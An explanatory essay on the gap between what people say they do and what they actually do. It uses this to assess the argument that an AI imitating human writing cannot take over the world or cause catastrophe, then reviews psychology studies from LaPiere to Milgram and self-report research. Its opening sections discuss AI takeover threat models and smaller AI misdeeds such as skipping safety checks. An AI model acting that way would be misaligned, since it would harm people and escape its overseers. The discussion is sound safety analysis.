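# The gap between written accounts of conduct and what people actually do

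## Why would imitating people limit what an AI system does?

The say-do gap is the difference between stated conduct, which is what people say they do, would do or should do, and enacted conduct, which is what they actually do, whether or not anyone records it. Social scientists have measured the gap for decades, often to find out how far they could trust questionnaires.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by imitating an enormous body of human writing. Some researchers have argued that a good enough imitator will do only what the people it imitates would do. This claimed limit is the imitation bound. If it holds, it rules out many possible disasters, because people have never caused them. But much of the writing consists of written accounts, that is, texts about what someone did, would do or ought to do, so how much the bound limits a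 model depends on how such accounts relate to people's actual conduct.

### How a language model learns to imitate

An imitation learner is a system that developers train to produce what a human would produce in the same context. Training requires a record of the situations a person faced and what the person did in each. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe the training for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. The network receives a context and assigns a probability to each action that might follow. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly so that the network would give more probability to the action the human took in that context. Each shift is called a gradient update. After a great many updates, developers use the network on new contexts.

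In a language model, the context is a stretch of text and the action is the next word (or, strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). Suppose the record contains a commuter's message to a friend, "The light was red, so I waited." The network receives everything up to "I". Early in training, it gives each word in its vocabulary a small probability, and the update slightly raises the probability of "waited" and lowers the rest. In other messages, people continue the same words with "stopped" or "braked". Over time, the network's probabilities for these words settle near how often people write each one.

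The network learns to imitate people by reducing a penalty on its predictions. For each word in the text, the penalty is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the network gave to the word the writer used. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a word given a probability of one half and 4.6 for a word given one in a hundred. The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each word actually comes next in human writing, so reducing it pushes the network towards writing as people do. To produce new text, a program draws a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

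Learning to predict a large body of text in this way is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or it may add four more questions, since both patterns occur on web pages. Developers then post-train the base model, which means training it further towards wanted answers or successful task outcomes. Some post-training is more imitation, using example answers that people wrote for the purpose. Some is reinforcement learning, in which a score for the result determines which outputs become more likely, with no human example to match.

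An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out its outputs as actions, such as commands, clicks or messages. The model still outputs words. If an agent writes a command to delete a folder, the program runs it and the folder is deleted, whereas a chatbot's user would only see the command as text.

### The imitation bound

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does that. Its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." For example, it will not plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Nobody has to write down a complete theory of good behaviour first, or foresee every way a machine might go wrong.

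Asking what a person would do in a machine's place is a little odd, so Christiano imagines the user operating the AI by remote control. The user still pursues their own interests but makes choices in exactly the format of the AI's outputs, and the predictor estimates the next choice from whatever sensor readings the AI has. If the user is bad at the task, as most people would be at moving a robot's joints by hand, one AI could help with the basic motions, and developers could train a second AI to imitate the user and the first AI together. Christiano nonetheless judges the approach seriously flawed, because real machines cannot match human performance exactly.

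Michael Cohen, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter, of Google DeepMind, defend a narrower claim. They think an advanced imitation learner is very unlikely to gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. Their basic argument is that no human has ever gained such control, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a poor imitation of any human on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well, so it will probably not do this.

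A more advanced imitation learner resembles people more closely, whereas in the usual account of dangerous AI, a more capable system is more worrying. Cohen and Hutter regard the goal of this training, "indistinguishability from humans", as safe in itself. They conclude that anyone who predicts catastrophe from it should show carefully, at every step, how a process that aims at likeness produces something so unlike people. They spend most of their paper answering six attempts to show this, and they do not extend the reassurance to reinforcement learning agents, which developers train for competence rather than likeness.

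The reasoning has a simple mathematical core, which neither text writes out. Let *P*(*E*) be the probability that a human does *E* in a given setting, and *Q*(*E*) the probability that the imitator does it there. If the two never differ by more than some small amount ε, whatever *E* may be, then

*Q*(*E*) ≤ *P*(*E*) + ε.

If humans never do *E*, *P*(*E*) is zero and the imitator does *E* with probability at most ε. Over a long task, ε can add up. If it is one in a million at each step, the imitator's chance of doing something no human would do is at most one in a thousand over a thousand steps.

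The inequality also shows that the bound is modest. It holds the imitator to human conduct, which includes lying, theft and frequent corner-cutting, and a faithful imitator would do these things about as often as people do. The copycat has one user, whom one might know and trust, but a base model learns from millions of strangers. The limit then changes from "anything you wouldn't do" to "anything that none of them would do", which rules out far less.

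A proposal called cognitive emulation relied on a similar human limit, though it copied people's reasoning rather than their outputs. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI safety start-up Conjecture, set the goal of "predictably boundable systems". Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes AI that follows the steps of human reasoning, with components of human-level ability, a human in the loop and no autonomous agents. Conjecture's *2 Years* describes the company as "all in" on the idea going into 2024. That December, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) presented the company's approach as "cognitive software". The effort seems to have ended there or soon after. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, the company's chief executive announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close, and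 moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI.

### What counts as an action

The *E* in the inequality has to be something that the training data record, and here the two versions of the bound come apart.

The data for Christiano's copycat are the user's own control signals. When the user stops the robot short of a wall, the stop is recorded without anyone having to describe it. This is a behaviour record, a trace made by the action or by an observer, such as a log, a sensor reading or a film, rather than by the actor's later account. Since the copycat's outputs have the same format as the user's, a limit on what appears in the data directly limits what the machine does.

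Cohen and Hutter also write of human "actions" throughout, and their argument covers imitation of any kind of action. But their example of what the data contain is text, specifically which word a human writes next, given the words so far. That description is correct for a language model, and sometimes it covers the whole act. Someone who writes a rude email or a computer program acts by writing, so a learner that trains on the email trains on the act itself. Most of what people do is not writing, though. If a man locks his front door, the act can enter a body of text only when somebody describes it, and the learner then gets an example of a person writing "I locked the door".

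Limits on what people can write can still limit what a system does in the world, as a thought experiment in the same paper suggests. A person types a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world, while an internet terminal carries out the character's actions as they are written. Cohen and Hutter argue that the real world is in no danger, because human writers do not know how to take it over. Writers can describe a conquest that works in the story, but they cannot write the steps that would work outside it, and a system that imitated them would not write those steps either.

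The argument that imitating people limits what an AI system does is strong when applied to world conquest, because no human text explains how to achieve it. It is much less clear whether the argument applies to smaller misdeeds. Any office worker knows how to read a colleague's private mail or skip a tedious safety check, and could easily write out the steps. Something other than ignorance restrains the people who don't do these things, and we would have to measure how much of that restraint appears in their writing.

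### Forecast, report, norm and deed

Different kinds of written accounts relate to conduct in different ways. The commuter from earlier, for example, cycles to work through a crossing where the light often stays red with no traffic in sight.

A survey asks a woman what she would do at a red light on an empty road, and she ticks "wait". She may well mean it, but she is sitting at a kitchen table, in no hurry, predicting what she would do at ten past eight on a wet morning.

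The message to her friend, "The light was red, so I waited", is a report, a statement of what someone did. It can be true or false, and by the time she wrote it, her memory and her wish to look sensible may have affected what she said. The sentence "Cyclists must stop at red lights" on her cycling club's website is a norm, a statement of what people ought to do. It does not describe anybody, so it would still state the rule correctly even if every member of the club ignored it.

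That morning she slowed down, looked both ways and rolled across on red. This is the enacted conduct. A traffic camera would have made a behaviour record of it, but there wasn't one, and nobody wrote it down.

The survey answer, the message and the web page agree, but none matches what she did on the ride. They omit both the offence and a useful precaution, that she looked both ways. A language model that trains on the three texts gets a consistent lesson, accurate as far as it goes, in how people write about red lights. The scoring rule treats "waited" as the right continuation of her message because she wrote that word, and the rule has no term for what she did at the light.

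Suppose developers connect such a model to a delivery robot, so that the text it writes controls when the robot turns and stops. If the model imitates people well, it will write what a person might have written about red lights. Does that limit only what the model writes about the crossing, or also what the robot does there?

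## How well do people's words predict their actions?

Since the 1930s, psychologists and sociologists have looked for people whose actions contradict what they say they would do, such as a cyclist who ticks "wait" on a survey and then rides through a red light. The best-known case comes from *Attitudes vs. Actions*, published in 1934 by Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University.

### A road trip and a letter

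Between 1930 and 1932, LaPiere travelled widely in the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was strong and backed by laws that limited immigration and barred land ownership and intermarriage. The party stopped at 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes and at 184 restaurants and cafes. Only one of these 251 establishments, a "rather inferior auto-camp" in LaPiere's words, turned them away. At 72 of the restaurants, he thought the staff treated them better than ordinary customers.

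Six months after the Chinese couple's visits, LaPiere wrote to the same places and asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" About half replied. Of the 128 replies, 118 (92%) said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. LaPiere also put the question to places the couple had never visited. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides on the study, gives those answers as 113 no, 14 unsure and one yes. Owners gave much the same answers whether or not the couple had visited, so the visits probably hadn't turned them against Chinese guests.

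The missing replies are a limited problem. Even if every owner who did not reply would have written "yes", there would still be at least 117 establishments that had served the couple and then said they would not serve such guests.

Other weaknesses are more serious. The words and the deeds may have come from different people, because a waiter or desk clerk served the couple while the owner or manager may have answered the letter. Dillehay raised this objection in 1973, according to *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a review of the field by Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues. LaPiere's presence may have made staff more willing to serve the couple, although staff also served them 31 times when he was absent. An owner who read the words "members of the Chinese race" may also have pictured someone quite different from the couple, who dressed well, spoke English without a foreign accent and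 were, in LaPiere's phrase, "skillful smilers".

The letter also may not have measured attitudes. Psychologists use "attitude" to mean how positively or negatively someone views a thing (roughly the definition in Tormala and Rucker's 2025 handbook chapter, *Attitudes*). LaPiere asked the owners what they would do, not whether they liked or disliked Chinese people, so Ajzen and colleagues class the answer as a stated intention.

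Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argued that later writers had commonly misread LaPiere's study. Dockery and Bedeian define a person's true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way. On that definition, the owners showed their real attitude in how they responded when a couple stood at the desk, so it could hardly conflict with their behaviour. In their reading, LaPiere found a gap between that tendency and whatever a questionnaire measures, and he was warning against trusting questionnaires. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, makes a similar point more bluntly, arguing that we infer attitudes only from behaviour, so it is nonsense to worry that the two don't match.

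Whichever definition one prefers, answering a letter and receiving guests are different acts, and the first was a very poor guide to the second.

A 2012 replication of LaPiere's study by Howerton, Meltzer and Olson, which Ajzen and colleagues describe, suggests one reason why people's written answers differ from their actions. The researchers emailed bed and breakfasts about a honeymoon booking. Owners declined or ignored the request more often when it seemed to come from a man with a male partner than when the couple seemed heterosexual, though there was no such difference for women. When the researchers telephoned a different set of bed and breakfasts, owners accepted every request, whatever the caller's apparent orientation. The pattern resembles LaPiere's, but this study compared email with telephone, and no couple arrived in person. Part of the gap LaPiere found may therefore come from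 how awkward it is to turn someone down directly.

### How strong is the link?

LaPiere's study cannot show whether the owners with the harshest views also behaved most harshly, because nearly all of them wrote the same answer and nearly all of them served the couple. To find out whether people's words predict their actions, a researcher needs people who differ in both. In 1937, Corey measured college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester, then let them mark their own tests on several occasions. Their attitudes had almost no relation to whether they cheated.

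By the late 1960s there were dozens of such studies. Researchers usually measure the link between attitudes and behaviour with a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that knowing someone's attitude doesn't help predict their behaviour, and 1 means that behaviour rises exactly in line with attitude. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the evidence, which included 42 studies according to a textbook by Frymier. The correlations ranged from close to zero to .60, but Wicker found that they were rarely above .30. The average was about .15, according to Goethe University Frankfurt. Wicker doubted that people have stable inner attitudes that guide both what they say and what they do, and he came close to telling psychologists to give up the idea.

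Later reviews found a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, pooled 88 studies in which researchers measured an attitude first and behaviour later, and found a mean correlation of .38 between the two.

A correlation of .38 is hard to picture without an example. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, half have a favourable attitude to giving blood at a clinic next month and half do not. Half of the 200 then give blood. If the correlation between attitude and action is .38, the group divides as follows.

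| | Gave blood | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Unfavourable attitude | 31 | 69 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

With even splits like these, the share of favourable people who act is (1 + *r*)/2, which here is 1.38/2, or 69%. Guessing each person's behaviour from their attitude would therefore be right 69 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. That improvement would help someone planning a blood drive, but 62 of the 200 people still do the opposite of what their attitude suggests. At Wicker's average correlation of .15, the guesses would be right only 57 or 58 times in 100.

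Some attitudes predict behaviour better than others. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) pooled 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants and found a stronger link when people could call their attitudes to mind easily and when those attitudes stayed stable over time. Direct experience also helped in a 1977 experiment by Regan and Fazio. Some participants read descriptions of five kinds of puzzle and looked at solved examples, while others worked on the puzzles themselves. Everyone then said how much each kind interested them and had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. Stated interest correlated with what they played at just over .50 among those who had tried the puzzles and about .20 among those who had only read about them.

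Attitudes also predict actions better when people have more at stake personally. Sivacek and Crano (1982) asked students about a proposed graduation exam, then gave them chances to oppose it by signing a petition or pledging hours of help. Correlations between attitudes and individual actions ranged from .24 to .42 among the third of students with the least at stake, and from .60 to .74 among the third with the most.

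Researchers often measure behaviour by asking people what they did, so the resulting correlation is between one set of words and another. (The next section covers how far such reports depart from records.) In *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior* (2021), a meta-analysis of why people save energy, attitudes correlated at .57 with what people intended to do, .31 with what they reported doing and .34 with what they actually did. The plausible range for the last figure runs from −.10 to .67, so the studies that measured actual behaviour cannot rule out that there is no link.

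An older review, *Attitudes and behavior*, still seems about right in concluding that the link between attitudes and behavior is large enough to show that attitudes matter, but too small for people's answers to serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures".

### Asking about the right act

Many of the weak results came from asking people about one thing and then measuring an action only loosely related to it. In one 1963 study, researchers measured white participants' general attitudes towards Black Americans and used them to try to predict whether a participant would sign a petition for longer library hours after watching a Black or a white person sign or refuse. A participant's views on race might slightly affect that decision, but their need for the library would affect it too.

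In 1977, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein turned this observation into a rule, the principle of compatibility. Any behaviour has four elements: an action, a target, a context and a time. Answers to a question predict a behaviour well only if the question specifies the same four elements at the same level of detail. "How do you feel about the church?" specifies only a target, while "Will you go to the service at St Mary's this Sunday?" specifies all four.

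Davidson and Jaccard (1979) found that married women's attitudes predicted their use of oral contraceptives better when the questions were more specific. They asked the same women several questions and compared each answer with whether the women used oral contraceptives over the next two years. Attitude to birth control correlated with use at only .08, attitude to oral contraceptives at .32, attitude to using them at .53, and attitude to using them in the next two years at .57.

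Ajzen and colleagues report that, across studies, how closely the question matched the act correlated .83 with how well the answers predicted the act. Ajzen and Fishbein proposed the principle and helped write the review, so Kraus's separate check is useful. In eight studies that varied the match and held everything else constant, Kraus found that attitudes to the act itself had an average correlation of .54 with behavior, compared with .13 for general attitudes. In the blood-donation table, these correlations correspond to 77 and about 56 right guesses in 100.

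General attitudes do predict something, namely a general pattern of behaviour. Two people who are equally fond of their church may show it differently, one with money and the other by organising the picnic. If we look only at donations, the second person seems inconsistent. Add up enough different acts and the accidents behind each one tend to cancel out. Suppose an attitude correlates at *r* with each of *n* acts, and the acts correlate at *c* with one another. The attitude's correlation with the total is then

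*R* = *r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

If an attitude correlates at .20 with each of 100 acts, and the acts correlate at .10 with one another, the attitude correlates at .61 with the total. Fishbein and Ajzen found a similar pattern in 1974, when they asked people about their attitudes toward religion and about 100 religious activities. The attitude measures predicted most single activities poorly but correlated at .61 to .71 with the total. Participants reported their own activities, which may have inflated these correlations.

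Both repairs work, and they limit what one can conclude from Wicker's low average. They also show how much has to be done before words predict an action. Ordinary writing is seldom as specific as the last question in the contraceptive study. A person's letters and posts may make clear what they think of honesty and still give little idea of whether they will return extra change at a particular till on a particular evening.

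### From intending to doing

An intention to do a particular act is the most specific thing people can state in advance, and intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes in general do. A 2002 review by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran pooled earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of .53 between intention and behaviour.

However, intentions predict behaviour less well over longer periods and when they change. In one analysis of condom use, intentions correlated at .60 with behaviour a month later and at .12 with behaviour a year later. In another study, students stated twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intention correlated at .58 with the studying they later reported among students whose answers had stayed much the same, and at .08 among those whose answers had shifted.

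Even a strong correlation between intentions and actions does not show that the intentions caused the actions. Someone who has jogged every morning for ten years will say they intend to jog tomorrow, and then jog, but habit might explain both. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. If intentions cause behaviour, the treated group should also act differently.

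Strengthening people's intentions also changed their behaviour, but only about half as much. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than 75% of the comparison group and did more of the behaviour than 64%.

When an act is socially approved, people who say they won't do it are much more likely to keep to their word than people who say they will. Ajzen and colleagues note that people who don't intend to do such a thing rarely do it, while people who do intend to may or may not. In a 1965 study by Linn, white female students said whether they would release photographs of themselves with a Black man for use in campaigns to improve race relations. Those who were unwilling later signed very few releases, and only about half of those who had expressed high willingness followed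 through. In health research on condoms, cancer screening and exercise, between 26% and 57% of people who intended to act did not.

Insincerity does not explain all of this gap. Many people who fail to do what they planned say they forgot. Getting people to decide when, where and how they will act makes them considerably more likely to follow through. Across 94 samples, such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. Forgetfulness and hypocrisy can produce the same gap between words and deeds, so a correlation cannot be used to distinguish them.

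### Is saying simply easier than doing?

The psychologist Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that much of the apparent inconsistency between words and deeds is an illusion. He argued that both can express the same disposition, but one usually requires a stronger disposition than the other.

Campbell used LaPiere's study as his example. Writing "no" to a stranger's letter is easier than turning away a polite couple standing in the lobby with their luggage. An owner with no prejudice would do neither, a fiercely prejudiced owner would do both, and an owner of middling prejudice would write "no" but then give the couple a room. That last owner looks inconsistent but has only refused when refusing was easier. An owner who wrote a welcoming letter and then turned the couple away would be truly inconsistent.

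Florian Kaiser and colleagues later gave the idea a mathematical form, borrowed from the theory of exams. Let θ be the strength of a person's disposition and δ the difficulty of an act. The probability *p* that the person does it is given by

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ − δ.

Suppose the cyclist's commitment to traffic rules is θ = 1. Ticking "wait" on a survey is easy, at δ = −2, so θ − δ is 3 and *p* is 95%. Waiting on an empty road when she is late and getting wet is harder, at δ = 2, so θ − δ is −1 and *p* is 27%. With the same commitment, she will usually tick "wait" and usually ride through. Kaiser's group ordered 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty in this way and could predict fairly well who would do which.

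Campbell's explanation implies that people who say yes and then don't act are only moderately disposed to act. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal tested this in 2004 by asking people to contribute to a scholarship fund, first hypothetically and then with real money. Some agreed hypothetically but declined when the money was real, yet their attitudes to contributing were just as favourable as those of the people who agreed both times. Sheeran found much the same in data on exercise. Ajzen and colleagues conclude that Campbell's explanation cannot explain every case, and that the question remains open for the rest.

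Even where Campbell is right, a person's words alone are rarely enough to predict their actions. His model explains how someone can be consistent and still write one thing and do another. To predict the action, a reader would need to know how much harder it is than the statement, which they can rarely tell from the statement itself.

### Forecasts and real choices

A correlation between what people say and what they do shows whether those who promise more also do more, but not whether people do as much as they promise. Suppose three people promise a charity $10, $6 and $2, and then give $5, $3 and $1. Their promises and gifts correlate perfectly, yet each person gave half of what they promised. To measure this kind of gap, researchers compare what people forecast they will do with what they choose when the choice is real. Several have done this for moral conduct, where people are most tempted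 to flatter themselves.

The most famous comparison comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University. In Milgram (1963), an experimenter ordered each participant to give another person electric shocks, using a machine with 30 marked levels up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor, who pounded on the wall and then fell silent. Yale psychology students had predicted that 1.2% of participants would give the maximum shock, according to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*. A group of psychiatrists predicted roughly one in a thousand. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) gave the full 450 volts.

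Milgram also described the experiment to 110 people and asked what they would do. All of them said they would refuse at some point, and nobody expected to go beyond 300 volts. Yet a textbook table from Macmillan shows that all 40 real participants went to at least 300 volts, the level at which some first refused to continue.

The 65% figure comes from one of 23 versions of the experiment, and obedience varied widely between them. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed unpublished material from Milgram's archive and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Some of those who obeyed may have thought they were harming nobody. This narrows the gap between forecast and conduct, but disbelief would have to account for nearly all of the obedient participants to close it. In a milder version of the experiment, published in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped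 everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70% were ready to continue past that point.

Milgram's participants faced the unusual pressure of a scientist giving orders, but Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) studied a much more ordinary choice. Some weeks before a charity flower sale, they asked Cornell students whether they would buy a daffodil. 83% said they would, and they guessed that 56% of their fellow students would. Afterwards, 43% had bought one. In a second study, people who imagined receiving $5 for taking part in an experiment expected to give $2.44 of it to charity and thought that others would give $1.83. People who actually received the $5 gave $1.53. The guesses about other people were also too high, but much closer. The students seem to have had a reasonable idea of how people behave but to have made an exception for themselves.

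Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance (2001) asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asks sexually harassing questions, such as whether people find them desirable. Most expected to confront him in some way, and 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one of the questions. The researchers then advertised a research assistant's job and put the same questions to 25 women who came for what they believed was a real interview. None refused to answer. The women who imagined the interview had expected to feel angry, but those who experienced it more often felt afraid.

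That difference in feeling may explain a good deal of the gap between what people predict and what they do. Someone can be angry at an imaginary interviewer without risking anything, but an applicant who wants the job has reasons to stay polite. Very few readers of the scenario would have been lying, but the scenario didn't make them feel those reasons, which were the most important part of the real situation.

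Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What We Say and What We Do*, tested whether people's answers to a hypothetical choice come closer to what they actually do when the question includes more of the situation. Participants could earn up to £20 by letting another person receive painful shocks, or give up money to prevent the shocks. When only asked about such a choice, nearly two thirds of people said they would never shock someone for money, but 96% of those who faced the real choice did so at least to some extent. In a second study, the researchers gradually added detail to the hypothetical version, and people's answers moved towards the real choices, as one would expect from the compatibility principle. When the question gives little detail, people have to imagine the rest, and they seem not to consider the money.

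In all of these cases, people behaved worse than they forecast. Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) found a gap that is harder to judge, using a version of the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Participants stood before two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. They were told that in 20 seconds a painful shock would hit the five mice unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Of the people who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, and of those who only read about the situation, 66% said they would.

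People were more willing to harm one animal for the sake of five in real life than when the choice was hypothetical. Whether that counts as better conduct depends on one's moral theory. Participants had also answered the standard written trolley problems, which philosophers and psychologists had used for decades to study how people make moral decisions. Those answers did not predict who would press the button.

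### Better than their word

A few studies find that people behave better than they predict. Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould (2011) used a computerised maths test with a supposed fault that let students reveal the answers by pressing a certain key. Some students took the test, while others only heard about the fault and predicted how much they would cheat. Those who took the test cheated less than the forecasters expected to. They also showed more bodily arousal, measured by signs such as heart rate and sweating, and this statistically accounted for part of their restraint.

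The result fits surprisingly well with the job interviews. In both experiments, the people making forecasts were calm and the people acting were nervous. Nerves kept the applicants from speaking up and the students from pressing the key. Both times, the forecasters left out what they would feel, so their forecasts made them look better or worse than they were, depending on what the feeling would have led them to do.

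Something similar may have happened to LaPiere's hotel owners. Courtesy to a guest in the lobby, and perhaps the wish to fill a room, encouraged them to serve the couple but mattered little when they answered a letter. Custom also affects what people write. In the 1930s, an American hotel owner could put racial exclusion in writing without embarrassment. Today many white people say they have no prejudice, but Goethe University Frankfurt points to field research in which landlords still discriminate against applicants with Arab or Black names. If these landlords talk as most people do, their gap between words and actions is the reverse of that of LaPiere's owners, who treated the couple better than their letters suggested.

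People sometimes overstate their virtue and sometimes understate it, so a learner that has only their writing can't correct for the gap by a fixed amount or treat their words as the worst to expect. A learner trained on LaPiere's letters would act more hostile than the owners did at the front desk, and one trained on the forecasts from the harassment study would act braver than the applicants did.

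## How do people's written accounts of themselves differ from the record?

A forecast can be wrong because the person has not yet faced the situation, but people's reports of what they have already done also often disagree with the record. Researchers have compared these reports with behaviour records such as attendance counts, phone logs and motion-sensor readings. The size of the disagreement depends on what people are describing, who will read the report and how easily a reader could catch a false claim.

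### Flattery, self-flattery and forgetting

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), the sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to theatre. People perform for whoever is watching and drop the performance backstage, as a waiter might be polite to customers at the table and rude about them in the kitchen. Psychologists call this self-presentation, which means trying to control what others think of us by choosing what to reveal and how. People can do this without lying, as when an applicant leaves a short, unhappy job off her CV.

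In 1990, the psychologists Mark Leary and Robin Kowalski divided self-presentation into two processes, motivation and construction. Motivation is how much someone cares about the impression they make, and it rises when the impression could win them something they want. Construction is how they create that impression. In *Looks and Lies*, Toma and Hancock apply this account to online dating and add that construction depends on the medium. People present themselves in a dating profile through a fixed set of words and photographs, but in person they use their bodies, from moment to moment.

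Social desirability bias is the tendency of survey respondents to give answers that make them look good. Lohr's *How Many People Attend Religious Services?* gives the examples of people who exaggerate their charitable donations and people who deny ever having shoplifted. In 1984, the psychologist Delroy Paulhus separated two sources of this bias, impression management, in which people knowingly adjust the truth for an audience, and self-deception, in which they believe the flattering answer. Greater privacy should reduce impression management because it removes the audience, but self-deceived people would write the same thing even in a private diary.

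People also make honest mistakes. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* that people find it especially hard to recall acts that are frequent and closely tied to the rest of daily life. Hardly anyone counts how often they check their phone, for example, so people have to estimate when asked. Answers about behaviour also depend strongly on a question's wording, format and context, according to *Self-reports*, a review of research on questionnaires.

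The cyclist's message about waiting at the red light could have come from impression management, self-deception or a muddled memory, and her friend would read the same sentence in each case.

### Voting, church and exercise

Election officials record who voted, though not for whom, so researchers can use the register to check whether people who say they voted did. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) note that respondents in the earliest National Election Studies, a long-running series of American surveys, overreported turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points. Simple forgetting seems an unlikely explanation, because it should also make some voters say they had stayed at home.

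Polls in the early 1990s suggested that about 40% of American Protestants and 50% of Catholics attended church in a given week. Churches keep no register to check these figures against, so Kirk Hadaway, Penny Marler and Mark Chaves studied attendance at Protestant churches in Ashtabula County, Ohio, and Catholic churches in 18 dioceses. According to Religion in the News, they counted people at services and in parking lots and checked with pastors. Their 1993 paper estimated that 20% of Protestants and 28% of Catholics attended weekly, roughly half of what the polls suggested. A later study, *More Evidence on U.S. Catholic Church Attendance*, estimated Catholic attendance at 26.7%, using data from 48 dioceses with about 38% of the country's Catholics.

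Some of the difference may come from who answers polls rather than from false answers. Robert Woodberry, who put the national churchgoing rate at about 29%, told the Los Angeles Times (*Researchers Challenge Data on Churchgoing*) that polls include too many churchgoers because they are easier to reach at home and more willing to talk. Hadaway replied with an estimate of 21% to 22% at most. The same problem affects the voting figures, since people who vote may also be more likely to answer a survey.

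Changing how a survey asks about church attendance helps show how much of the gap is misreporting. Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson, quoted in Gelman (2006), compared ordinary interviews with forms that people filled in themselves and with questions about how they had spent their time. Each alternative cut claims of weekly attendance by about a third, which sampling alone would not explain. Cutting the 40% figure for Protestants by a third would leave about 27%, closing two thirds of the gap between the poll and the count. Churchgoers' greater willingness to answer surveys, which Woodberry describes, could account for much of the rest.

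The gap seems even larger for exercise. Richard Troiano and colleagues (2008) used accelerometers, or wearable motion sensors, to measure how active Americans were. According to *Comparisons of intensity-duration patterns of physical activity*, about half of adults reported enough exercise to meet official guidelines, but the sensors showed that far fewer than 5% did.

Much of this gap may be unrelated to vanity. People often mistake light activity for moderate activity and round up their minutes. They may also count exercise that the guidelines exclude. *New insights into discrepancies*, a study of women's activity, notes that the 2008 American guidelines counted only stretches of at least ten minutes. Under that rule, a woman who walked briskly to the bus for eight minutes each day could sincerely report exercise that did not count. Accelerometers also make errors, such as missing much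 of the effort of carrying loads on a building site.

A record of behaviour avoids the actor's vanity and poor memory, but researchers still have to interpret it, for example by deciding how much movement counts as moderate exercise. *Proportion of Adults Meeting the 2018 Physical Activity Guidelines for Americans* applied different guidelines and thresholds to national accelerometer data, and the share of adults who exercised enough ranged from 3.4% to 95.6%. *Analysis of Physical Activity Using Wearable Health Technology in US Adults* found that 21.6% of 13,947 people with Fitbit trackers met the 2018 guidelines, though people who wear trackers may be fitter than average. The famous contrast between the half of adults who say they exercise enough and the under 5% who do so by accelerometer therefore probably exaggerates how much people overstate their exercise.

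### When everyone is wrong by the same amount

Like the promises to charity earlier, reports can be a perfect guide to who does more and still be wrong on average. They can also be right on average and a poor guide to individuals. Let *T* be what a person really did, *b* an error that everybody shares, and *e* a personal error that averages zero across people. Then

report = *T* + *b* + *e*.

If the personal errors are unrelated to the truth, the correlation between reports and truth is

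*r* = σ*_T_* / √(σ*_T_*² + σ*_e_*²),

where σ*_T_* and σ*_e_* measure how widely the true values and the personal errors vary. The shared error *b* does not appear, and it is also the easier one to correct. If everybody took ten pounds off their weight, anyone who knew about the habit could add the ten pounds back.

For *Separating Fact From Fiction*, Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008) invited 40 men and 40 women in New York who used online dating to a laboratory. The recruitment advertisements mentioned self-presentation but not deception. Each person first rated the accuracy of their own printed profile. The researchers then measured their height and weight and took their age from their driving licence.

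Of the 80 daters, 81% were wrong about at least one of height, weight and age, even though the researchers allowed half an inch for height and five pounds for weight. Most errors were small. Profiles differed from the measurements by an average of 0.77 inches, 9 pounds and about half a year. Women understated their weight by 8.5 pounds on average and men by about 2, while men overstated their height by about half an inch. The daters seem to have been aware of their errors, because those with larger errors tended to rate their own profiles as less accurate.

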